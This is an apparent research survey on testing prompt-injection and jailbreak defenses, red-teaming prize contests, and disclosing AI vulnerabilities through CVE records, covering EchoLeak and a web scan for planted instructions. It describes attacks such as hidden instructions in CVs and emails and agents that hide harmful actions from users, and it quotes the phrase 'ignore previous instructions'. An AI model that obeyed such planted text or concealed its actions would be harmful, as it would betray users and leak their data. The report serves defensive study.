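Progent held up, but the test was easy. The adapted attack did worse than the original, so it was probably a poor adaptation. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their new wording was less persuasive to the agent. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better in each setting, which would raise the average success rate to 4.8%. No attack succeeded in the office setting even without a defense, so only the other two settings test Progent. *AutoDojo* provides better evidence for Progent because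 its test was more demanding and the attack success rate was still low.

In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Later studies found conditions in which restrictions fail. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that run commands on a computer, then tested five models on 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attacks, possibly because a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a rule about which tools to allow achieves little. This result may not apply to the original systems.

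*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a gap in CaMeL's protection when agents send each other messages. CaMeL treats a tool's output as untrusted, but one agent may pass planted text to another in a message. If the second agent's planning model treats the message as a request, the text can change its plan. A company could therefore protect each agent with CaMeL and still have an unprotected system.

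Defenses that check an agent's actions can also rely on the same kind of judgment as a filter. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate websites. One of the defenses, DeAction, uses a model to judge from a screenshot whether each proposed action fits the user's task. For agents that see only screenshots, adaptive attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average across ten defense setups, so even the best setup can have stopped at most about 81% of attacks. Fixed rules held up better in the other studies, but only where someone could write rules that matched the task.

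### Evidence on what publication rewards

Repeat tests have changed what is known about these defenses, so it matters whether researchers have a reason to run them. USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, invited papers for 2026 that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results". For 2027, it lists "No Replication submissions" among the main changes, without giving a reason. Both of its calls for papers name originality as a criterion. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks for "novel research contributions". Both conferences also accept papers that organize and reassess existing knowledge.

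A repeat test can still get published if its results are dramatic. The study that overturned the results of 12 defenses appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. LaunchSafe's test, by contrast, mostly confirmed what Progent's designers had reported. Reviewers may prefer papers that overturn earlier results, but two examples can't establish that.

Li and colleagues surveyed recent papers at leading AI and security conferences and found that 79% of the work focused on defenses, almost none of which they considered ready for use. This is consistent with the idea that researchers are rewarded more for inventing a defense than for maintaining one. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that companies badly want a defense that works.

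The evidence that publication rewards speed is weaker. USENIX limits each author to seven papers per submission cycle, and IEEE S&P to six. These limits suggest that some authors submit many papers at once, which leaves them little time to attack each defense thoroughly. But the limits don't show that hurried work is more likely to be accepted.

There is some indirect evidence about maintenance. *INFUSE* tested a substitute for CaMeL because moving the full system to a new setting was too much work for the study. Chu and colleagues found that tidier benchmark code brought no clear gain in citations, which also suggests that maintenance earns little credit.

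Many defense papers reported near-zero attack success rates that did not hold up in later tests. The defenses' designers may have chosen weak attacks because a striking number is easier to publish, or they may have lacked a good automated attack and the money for human testers. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare reviewers' decisions on similar papers with strong and weak results. In the meantime, conferences could ask for better tests. USENIX's guidance for machine learning papers requires them to describe the attacker and how practical the attack is, but not to test against an attacker who knows the defense.

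### Rules on ethics, vendors and artifacts

Conferences also influence what happens to a flaw before publication. The table compares three calls for papers. Artifacts are the code, data and other material behind a paper.

| Subject | USENIX Security 2026 | USENIX Security 2027 | IEEE S&P 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics discussion | Required appendix | Recommended appendix | Required field on the submission form, and a section in accepted papers |
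| Telling the vendor | As soon as researchers find a vulnerability, unless they have a strong reason to wait | No deadline in the call, which refers authors to the 2026 guidelines | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions |
| Artifacts | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions | Strongly encouraged |
| Replication papers | Invited | Not accepted | No separate category |

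Reviewers can enforce these rules. For 2026, USENIX warned that it might reject a paper if its authors had not told the vendor before submission and had no convincing argument for waiting. At IEEE S&P, a research ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag, and failure to disclose can count against a paper. An accepted paper appears with a short public statement of the reviewers' remaining concerns, which could warn readers about a weak test.

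Artifact rules differ more. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX rejects papers if authors refuse to share artifacts, even after conditional acceptance. Its calls for papers allow exceptions, including for material that attackers could misuse. For 2027, USENIX wants authors to show reviewers such material if possible, even if they never make it public. At IEEE S&P, a committee checks whether artifacts are available, work and reproduce the results, but authors decide whether to take part.

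Two other large security conferences, ACM CCS and NDSS, also have ethics policies, but the four have no common standard. The 2026 paper template for ACM CCS adopts the USENIX Security 2026 ethics policy, so those guidelines still have influence even though USENIX Security has since relaxed its own requirement. Among machine learning conferences, NeurIPS in 2025 required authors to complete a checklist on ethics, possible harms and reproducibility, but not to release code.

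### Whether to release attack material

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could misuse their methods but argue that not publishing would be more dangerous, because companies would keep installing defenses that only appear to work. They describe their methods and print shortened examples of successful attacks. Ma and colleagues went further and released their software with a library of ready-made attacks.

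Owiredu-Ashley, whose small test of three leading models produced four jailbreaks, by contrast withholds the exact wording of the prompts, which could help attackers more than it helps research. The paper names only the general approaches that worked. It also withholds two of the five harmful goals. Other researchers can ask for the missing material.

Withholding the prompts has limited effect, because the paper lists the model that wrote the attacks among its releases. Someone with that model could generate new prompts, much as Fang and colleagues' agents could rebuild jailbreaks without the original code. It still adds work for an attacker with little skill or time.

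Owiredu-Ashley also told no vendor before publication, on the grounds that the general approaches were already well known and the test had found no new technical vulnerability. But a vendor that knows such jailbreaks exist may still not know that its current model fails on a particular request. Three of the four jailbreaks worked on the first attempt, and one approach worked on models from two companies, so both had a failure to check. A short private message with the prompts would not have helped attackers. The argument against sending one is that vendors already receive many reports of familiar problems and have to read them all.

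Releasing the prompts from an attack lets others check the original result, but the prompts soon become another fixed set of old attacks that developers can train against. A method that generates new attacks is more useful for testing the next defense, but also more useful to attackers. The exception in the USENIX rules for material that attackers could misuse is a compromise. It lets reviewers check the evidence without making it public, but researchers who want to repeat the test later would still have to ask the authors.

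### Approval by employers

Researchers at AI companies may need permission to publish. IEEE S&P makes authors responsible for obtaining any clearance, so an employer can stop a paper before it is submitted. Companies sometimes allow unflattering results to be published. Google DeepMind staff, for example, were among those who reported an attack success rate above 90% against Model Armor, a Google product.

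Readers cannot tell from one published paper how many others a company delayed, changed or stopped. IEEE S&P requires authors to declare financial interests, so readers can learn from a declaration that an author works for a vendor, but not whether the vendor removed a result.

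## Prize contests as large experiments

A research team can rarely hire hundreds of skilled human attackers. A prize contest attracts them by offering money to whoever attacks best.

### How a contest produces data

The organizers choose the targets, define success and give everyone the same access. Participants attack the targets through a website that records every attempt, including the failures. A program, a model or a panel of people judges the results, and a scoring rule determines the prizes from those judgments.

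A contest removes several obstacles that normally keep flaws from becoming known. Participants have permission to attack, they know where to send what they find, and someone has promised to judge it. But the organizers decide in advance which flaws count, and participants have little reason to spend time on any others.

### Scoring rules in HackAPrompt

In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) describe an early contest with ten challenges and three models. Participants had to make a model abandon its task, such as translation, and print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Both results were harmless, and a program could check them. Participants solved nine challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

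On the practice page, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts that teams entered for scoring. The second rate was higher because teams had tried out their prompts first and entered the ones that worked, not because the models were weaker.

For a challenge of difficulty d and a prompt of L tokens, the score was

d × (100,000 − L)

and attacks on ChatGPT earned double. A separate $2,000 prize rewarded attacks on FlanT5-XXL, an open model. The organizers expected most people to attack GPT-3, the default on the practice page, but it received only 10% of the prompts there. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the ChatGPT bonus and the FlanT5-XXL prize.

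The length penalty took only 0.5% of the points from a 500-token prompt, but it mattered to teams competing for the last few points, and prompts became shorter as the deadline approached. Nasr and colleagues gave length more weight in the human contest that accompanied their tests of defenses. They paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a rival could take over the prize with a shorter one. Short prompts are easier to study, but criminals who hide text in web pages may not care about its length.

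### Paying for reports at DEF CON

In August 2024, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference paid for written reports instead of successful prompts. Participants examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, its filter for harmful requests (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). A report had to show that the system fell short of its model card, the document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. The organizers had deliberately made the card's claims too strong.

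A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner judged whether each flaw was important, well supported and inconsistent with the card. The panel most often rejected reports that gave only one example of a known type of failure, because it wanted evidence that the failure was systematic.

During the first day, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts and $500 awards for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer disliked the change but went on to win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for demonstrating systematic failures. He earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the earlier $50 awards. This is only one person's case, but it shows that a payment rule can change what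 someone looks for.

Most reports described ways around the filter, but a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. In response, the panel changed the model card to exclude legal advice, which warned users but did not change the model.

### Team success in LLMail-Inject

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest simulated an email assistant. Participants had to write an email that the assistant would retrieve, that its defenses would miss, and that would make it send a specified message to a specified address (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) says the contest aimed to improve defenses and raise awareness of these attacks.

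The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew about 371,000 submissions. Around 180,000 reached the model undetected, 7,200 of those triggered the email tool, and 3,000 met every condition, which is 0.8% of the total. Of the submissions the defenses detected, 19% triggered the tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones, apparently because attackers had to weaken an attack to disguise it.

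The figure of 0.8% says little about how secure the assistant was. Some submissions were not attacks at all, because participants also sent harmless emails to see how the defenses reacted. Teams also tended to work on one level and then reuse what they had learned on others. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore prefer the team success rate:

team success rate = teams that solved a level / teams that attempted it

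In the scenario that required stealing a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried beat a text classifier protecting GPT-4o-mini, 32% beat another language model acting as the filter, and 17% beat all the defenses combined. Across all scenarios, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before beating the classifier and 506 before beating the language-model filter. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate how hard the levels were.

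The scoring rule favored difficult levels. Each time another team solved a level, every team's points for it fell by 15%, so a level that ten teams had solved was worth about a fifth of its original value. The rule also gave teams a reason to keep their methods secret until the contest ended.

The end date also depended on the results. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024), the organizers could extend the contest if at least 10% of the levels had each been solved by three or fewer teams. The contest ran two weeks past its original end date. Extending a contest because few teams have solved some levels tends to increase the number of solutions.

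For a second phase in March and April 2025, Microsoft strengthened the defenses and blocked close copies of successful earlier attacks. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defenses were combined. Because Microsoft changed several defenses at once, the result does not show which change helped.

### Contests on agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. Participants attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. In one, they had to make an agent acting as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. Participants got every model to produce every type of harmful behavior tested. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

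An automated judge gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants have a reason to appeal when the judge wrongly rejects an attack but not when it wrongly accepts one. Appeals therefore mainly correct wrong rejections, which raises the success rate. Gray Swan applied a stricter judge before choosing attacks for its later benchmark.

A successor contest covered only indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text reaches the agent through outside material. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report its results for 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

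These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack also had to be concealed to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment test. An attack that fails that test can still do damage, such as deleting a company's files.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November, lists rounds up to August. It also describes a new three-week contest on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. Using these harnesses should reduce the dependence on simulated workplaces.

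Microsoft has also held a contest on live products. *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) reports over 600 submissions about Microsoft's Copilot assistants and cloud services and more than $1.6 million in awards, or roughly $2,700 per submission. LLMail-Inject's prize pool came to less than 3 cents per first-phase submission. The amounts differ mostly because a Zero Day Quest submission reported a possible vulnerability in a real product, while an LLMail-Inject submission could be a single failed guess.

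### The search for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic used two contests to test its constitutional classifiers, filters that screen what users send to a model and what the model writes. It wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to a paid test with ten forbidden questions and rewards of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 of them actively participated. The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail, nobody got more than six answers.

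Willison was disappointed that the test aimed only for a universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable help with most steps of a complex process. That is a good reason to measure universal jailbreaks, but "no universal jailbreak" is easy to misread as "no jailbreak", and participants did extract some harmful information.

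One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged a response. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the deployment and not to the classifiers, though an attacker would have received the text either way. The DEF CON panel similarly found that the event's connection between WildGuard and OLMo was more permissive than intended. In both cases, the organizers found the error only while examining attacks on the model. Both cases support the argument in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) that AI red teaming concentrates on models and neglects the systems around them.

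Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demonstration held in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. It judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The successes may have come from the money, the extra time or both.

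The first test could have ended without a success even if its system had been no stronger than the one in the second test. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is e<sup>−4,720/3,700</sup>, or about 28%. The two tests also used different systems and questions, and the prototype in the paid test refused many harmless requests, which probably made it harder to break.

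The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the filters during the week. The company has continued to use outside attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) credits paid testing supported by the bug bounty company HackerOne, and tests by the British and American government institutes and the research group FAR.AI.

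### Attempts that succeed and systems that break

The table gives the size of each contest. The units differ too much for a ranking.

| Contest | Participants | Activity | Outcome | Prize money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HackAPrompt | over 2,800 | over 600,000 prompts | about 78,000 successes | $37,500 |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 | 200 reports | awards from $50 to $1,000 | $7,400 paid of $10,000 |
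| LLMail-Inject | 839 | 461,640 submissions | about 3,000 successes in the first phase | $10,000 for the first phase |
| Agent contest, 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million attempts | over 62,000 successes | $171,800 |
| Indirect injection contest | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes | $40,000 |
| Anthropic's paid test | 183 active | about 4,720 hours | no universal jailbreak | up to $15,000 offered |
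| Anthropic's demonstration | 339 | about 3,700 hours | four passed, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 |

The share of attempts that succeed can differ greatly from the share of systems that attackers can break. Suppose contestants send 10,000 CVs with hidden instructions to ten recruiting assistants.

| What happens | Successful attempts | Share of attempts | Share of assistants broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
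| Each assistant gets 1,000 CVs. Nine fail 10 times each, and one never fails. | 90 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Each assistant gets 1,000 CVs. One fails 900 times, and nine never fail. | 900 | 9% | 10% |
| The assistants are the same as in the row above, but the weak one gets 5,500 CVs and the others get 500 each. | 4,950 | 49.5% | 10% |

The first group of assistants has the lowest share of successful attempts, yet attackers can break nearly all of them. The share in the last row is more than five times that in the row above only because contestants preferred the easy target.

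The real contests show the same gap. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). In the 2025 agent contest, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the average success rate per session was 12.7%, presumably because a session could include several attempts. The success rate by type of behavior was 100% for every model, meaning that at least one attack succeeded for each type.

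The share of systems broken also depends on how many attempts attackers make. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If an attack on a scenario works once in 1,000 independent attempts, 324 attempts have a 28% chance of breaking it. The 24 unbroken scenarios may therefore include some that attackers would break in a longer contest.

Neither share predicts how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the conversation leading up to the attack and asked vendors to turn off their extra filters. The researchers describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. This bound is reasonable for an average attacker with less information, but an expert could do better than the average contestant.

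### A few people and many copies

Contest attempts are not independent, because people repeat what works. In the indirect injection contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of activity, or about 4,800 attempts each. One participant contributed 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and 9 models, but they were nearly identical and amount to little more than one discovery.

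This makes the results less precise than the number of attempts suggests. With m attempts per person and a correlation of r between one person's results, the margin of error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is only 0.01 and m is 4,800, the margin is about seven times as wide. The contest's overall success rate of 3.2% would then be uncertain by about half a percentage point rather than less than a tenth of a point. Small differences between models, such as 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, may be due to chance. The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is much harder to explain by chance.

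Differences in how much attention attackers gave each model are also unlikely to explain that gap. The website hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each participant, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers. In the 2025 agent contest, by contrast, OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had already practiced their attacks, which may have raised the success rate of attacks against it.

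### What organizers release

Schulhoff and colleagues published the HackAPrompt prompts, and Microsoft published every LLMail-Inject submission. Microsoft kept its own text classifier private but released the classifier's verdicts, so others can recalculate the results. Participants agreed to publication when they signed up.

Gray Swan has been more cautious. It keeps the benchmark from the 2025 agent contest private to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training models on it. From the indirect injection contest, it published the test software and 95 attacks on the open model Qwen, none of which worked on the commercial models. This protects users, but it means outsiders cannot use the published attacks to check the results for commercial models.

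Independent checking would be useful because the companies under test help run these contests. Anthropic proposed the indirect injection contest and commented on its design, and attacks succeeded least often against its models. OpenAI and Meta staff also contributed to the paper. Hiding the models' names prevented participants from favoring a company but could not remove any bias in the choice of scenarios.

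Gray Swan gives the full data to the British and American government institutes, but it gives each participating company only the attacks on its own models and on open models. A company may therefore not receive an attack that someone tried only on a competitor's model, even though the attacks that beat the strongest models transfer best. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, and the share that worked on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%.

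## Vulnerability databases, incident records and mandatory reports

Contest organizers have a log of every attack on their targets, but nobody has one for AI products in ordinary use. The public learns about flaws in these products and attacks on them from documents that somebody chose to write, such as security advisories and news stories, or that a law required. Each kind of document has its own criteria for what to include, and many flaws in hosted AI systems do not meet them.

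### Who issues records and advisories

Vendors, open-source foundations, national response teams, researchers and bug bounty companies can all issue CVE records, each within a scope that the CVE Program has approved. Vendors usually write the advisories for their own products. GitHub keeps a database of advisories on open-source packages, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores to CVE records.

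The CVE Program's rules require each record to name at least one affected product and link to a public source other than the record itself, so someone must publish an account of the vulnerability elsewhere by the time the record appears. The rules also advise against assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. A flaw in a recruiting assistant that an employer built for its own staff, for example, will normally get no record.

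The number of records is a poor guide to the number of exposed products. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one identifier, while products with separate vulnerable code should each get their own. Suppose the hidden line in a CV works on recruiting assistants from four companies that rent the same model. This could be counted as one vulnerability, because the model is shared, or as four, because each company connected the model to its booking tool in its own way.

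Getting a CVE record can also take time when the vendor does not issue its own. At the CVE Program's July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues at the authorities of last resort, which often need an overloaded vendor to confirm that a finding is real.

### When the vendor fixes its own servers

According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), cloud providers used to disclose vulnerabilities in their services only when customers had to act. The CVE rules supported this practice. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a 2019 rule allowed an identifier for a cloud vulnerability only if customers or peers had to act to resolve it.

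The CVE program has advised disclosing seriously harmful vulnerabilities, whether or not customers have to act, since its new rules of May 2024. A month after those rules, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE records for all critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services. It added a filter to its update guide that lets customers see only the records that require action. A record that covers only hosted products must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Microsoft was still using the tag in 2026, for example in a record about its Azure cloud, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-41105*.

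OpenAI's policy is narrower. OpenAI (2025) issues CVE IDs for its own products but will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". The policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations and refers people to other channels for them. It also covers only vulnerabilities found outside the company's standard internal security processes, so a flaw that OpenAI's own testers find need not receive a CVE ID.

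The CVE rules only partly conflict with this policy. They recommend disclosure but do not require it, so a vendor that stays silent breaks no rule. OpenAI's word "generally" also allows exceptions, but a refusal whose only stated reason was "server-side" would be hard to reconcile with the ban on deciding by type of technology alone.

If a vendor refuses, the decision passes to a higher body in the CVE Program once the flaw is public. But OpenAI asks finders not to disclose a flaw while it works on a fix. By the time they are free to publish, the flaw may be gone, and the higher body then has to judge a system that has since changed. Such cases lead to some of the disputes that finders describe in case reports.

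Even people who work with the rules disagree about hosted services. A January 2026 mailing list post in The Mail Archive discusses two identifiers for vulnerabilities in hosted software that were no longer published as normal records. The post argues that leaving them up with the hosted-service tag would have been acceptable, and even preferable.

People also disagree about whether a model should have a CVE record at all. NVIDIA argues that in most cases it should not, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load the model. A working group of the CVE Program has drafted guidance on when AI flaws should get identifiers, and the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* report its view that most issues arise in applications of models. Assigning flaws to applications is a reasonable way to decide who should repair what, but it means that a jailbreak of a bare model, the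 subject of most of the attack papers that Iyer and colleagues reviewed, will rarely enter the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

If a six-month pilot works, AI companies may soon add many more records to the CVE catalogue, but the records will cover other people's software rather than flaws in AI systems. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI developers issue identifiers for vulnerabilities that their models find in that software. They could not do so for a vendor that issues its own identifiers, and they would have to give other vendors 72 hours before issuing one.

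### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email and documents. An attacker could plant instructions in a message that would later make Copilot send out private information without the user clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May and had no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft published an advisory in June, rated the vulnerability critical and told customers they did not need to do anything.

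The repair took between 90 and 150 days, depending on the exact dates in January and May. Until then, customers could not protect themselves because they did not know about the problem.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the CVE record. Microsoft reserved the identifier on April 9 and published the record on June 11 with the hosted-service tag. The record has a dash in place of a version number. Its one-sentence description calls the flaw an "Ai command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. A customer can learn from it that the flaw existed, but not for how long or which data were at risk.

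The EchoLeak record is also easy to miss in a search. It does not contain the phrase "prompt injection", and Microsoft classified the vulnerability under a general weakness for injection, although the standard list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), already had a specific entry for input to language models. That entry was submitted in June 2024, according to CIRCL's history of it. The record for the GitLab prompt injection uses the specific entry, so a researcher who filtered by it would find GitLab and miss EchoLeak.

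Microsoft scored the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, while the NVD scored it at 7.5, which is high. Microsoft judged that an attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, and the NVD judged that it could do neither. Any study that counts critical vulnerabilities has to choose which score to use when they differ like this.

### Two studies of recorded vulnerabilities

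In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. They read each package's documentation and judged that 84 were built around language models, 16 often supported such systems, and 33 had little to do with them.

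Most of the advisories describe ordinary programming mistakes, and Shifat and colleagues found no new type of weakness specific to language models. The most common weakness, with 24 cases, was code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code. There were 22 cases each of command injection and unsafe deserialization; in the latter, a program loads an untrusted data file that can trigger harmful actions. About a fifth of the vulnerabilities had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

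That finding partly reflects how advisories are labelled. Whoever writes an advisory picks a weakness from an existing list, and a general label can hide a prompt injection, as it did with EchoLeak. Two of the researchers therefore read a random sample of 100 of the 260 advisories on packages connected with language models. They applied ten risk categories from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and could assign more than one category to an advisory.

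| Risk category | Advisories out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Supply chain (models, data, tools or packages from others) | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much freedom or permission to act) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 17 |
| Unsafe handling of model output | 12 |
| Poisoned data or models | 7 |
| Weaknesses in stored text representations | 1 |

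With a sample of 100, prompt injection could plausibly account for anywhere from 12% to 24% of all 260 advisories. Supply chain risk is common partly because GitHub's advisories concern packages that other programmers install, so nearly any of the flaws could affect software that depends on the package. None of the 100 advisories concerned leaked system prompts or misinformation. Shifat and colleagues suggest that people may not report such problems as advisories.

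Prompt injection usually appeared alongside other weaknesses. Of the 18 cases, 13 also involved excessive agency or unsafe handling of output. Each was present in 10 cases, and both were present in 7. In a typical case, an attacker's text shapes what the model passes to a tool, and the tool runs it as a command. A programmer can stop the tool from doing this without making the model more resistant to prompt injection.

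GitHub advisories have fields for the package, affected versions, severity and weakness, but none for whether a model was involved, so readers have to work out the model's role from the description. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify CVE records from 2021 to 2025 as unrelated to AI, in the AI supply chain, or involving attacks on AI itself. An extra field, filled in by the person who knows the flaw best, would save much of this work.

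*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, May 2026) used a stricter test, counting a vulnerability only if the attack required the model to do something, such as write code that the application then ran. The team searched three databases for vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and found 2,888. Five security researchers checked these by hand, and only 41 (1.4%) met the test. Another 75 were in systems built on language models but did not require the model to act.

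In 20 of the 41 cases, the application ran code or an expression that the model had written. Seven involved database queries from the model, seven involved tools it had chosen or directed, and the other seven involved output that the application displayed or interpreted unsafely. Four injection weaknesses accounted for 65.9% of the cases. Just over half (51.2%) were critical, compared with about a fifth of the GitHub advisories.

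| | Shifat and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Advisories that contain AI-related terms | All recorded vulnerabilities in 230 components |
| Test for inclusion | The package is connected with language models | The attack needs the model to act |
| Vulnerabilities kept | 260, of which 100 labeled by hand | 41 |
| Main finding | Ordinary weaknesses, often in the supply chain | Model output that reaches code, queries or tools |
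| Share rated critical | About 20% of all 295 | 51.2% |

The two studies are compatible. An attacker can exploit a badly written file loader in an AI package without involving the model, so that vulnerability belongs in the GitHub study but fails the stricter test. Cases that pass the test also tend to be severe. An attacker who can make a model write code that the application then runs may gain control of the computer, which normally earns a high severity score. A bad answer alone does not receive such a score and is probably not recorded.

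The higher severity therefore applies to applications that act on a model's output without checking it. It does not show that prompt injection is usually critical. With only 41 cases, the true share for such vulnerabilities could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%.

Ma and colleagues found that the vulnerabilities involving models were also harder to repair automatically. They tested 20 combinations of repair program and model, and 16 fixed no cases in at least one category. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. If human programmers have similar trouble, these flaws will take longer to fix, though the study did not measure that.

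Both studies depend on open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. Neither could include EchoLeak, because Copilot is a closed product on Microsoft's servers. Their results apply to the software that developers build around models, but provide little evidence about flaws in the large hosted services that most people use.

### Records of attacks in use

A vulnerability record shows that an attack was possible. Finding out whether anyone carried it out requires other sources.

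The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, gathers news stories and other published accounts of harm or near harm involving AI. Anyone can submit an account, and editors group accounts of the same incident. The database works best for harm that people notice and journalists want to write about, such as a deepfake of a celebrity. It is likely to miss cases such as a hidden line in a CV that moves one applicant up a ranking, because the other applicants can't tell why they weren't called. A rise in the number of recorded incidents may reflect more harm, more press interest or more volunteers.

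Security companies and AI vendors also publish threat reports based on attacks they have seen. Many of these concern criminals who use AI as a tool. Cybersecurity Dive's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* describes a case in which the security company CrowdStrike found that an attacker had told one Claude Code agent to supervise another. The attacker broke into ordinary computer systems at 15 or more Argentine healthcare organizations, so the case shows what attackers can do with an AI product but doesn't indicate how often they attack one. Much of a Google threat report also covers attackers' use of AI, and Google says it disables accounts that misuse its Gemini models.

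A vendor sees only its own customers or users. Google's logs will not show someone who runs a downloaded model at home, or an attack that Google fails to recognize. Vendors also choose which cases to publish, and closing a criminal's account makes better publicity than leaking a customer's data through the company's assistant.

Scans of the public web do not depend on vendors or journalists. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for instructions planted for AI systems. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts and used 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". The researchers then reviewed the matches, in groups where possible. Many of the matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The researchers confirmed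 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as planted instructions, on 9,676 pages (about 8 in every million) and 285 hosts. They found another 3,312 through two search engines for internet-connected devices.

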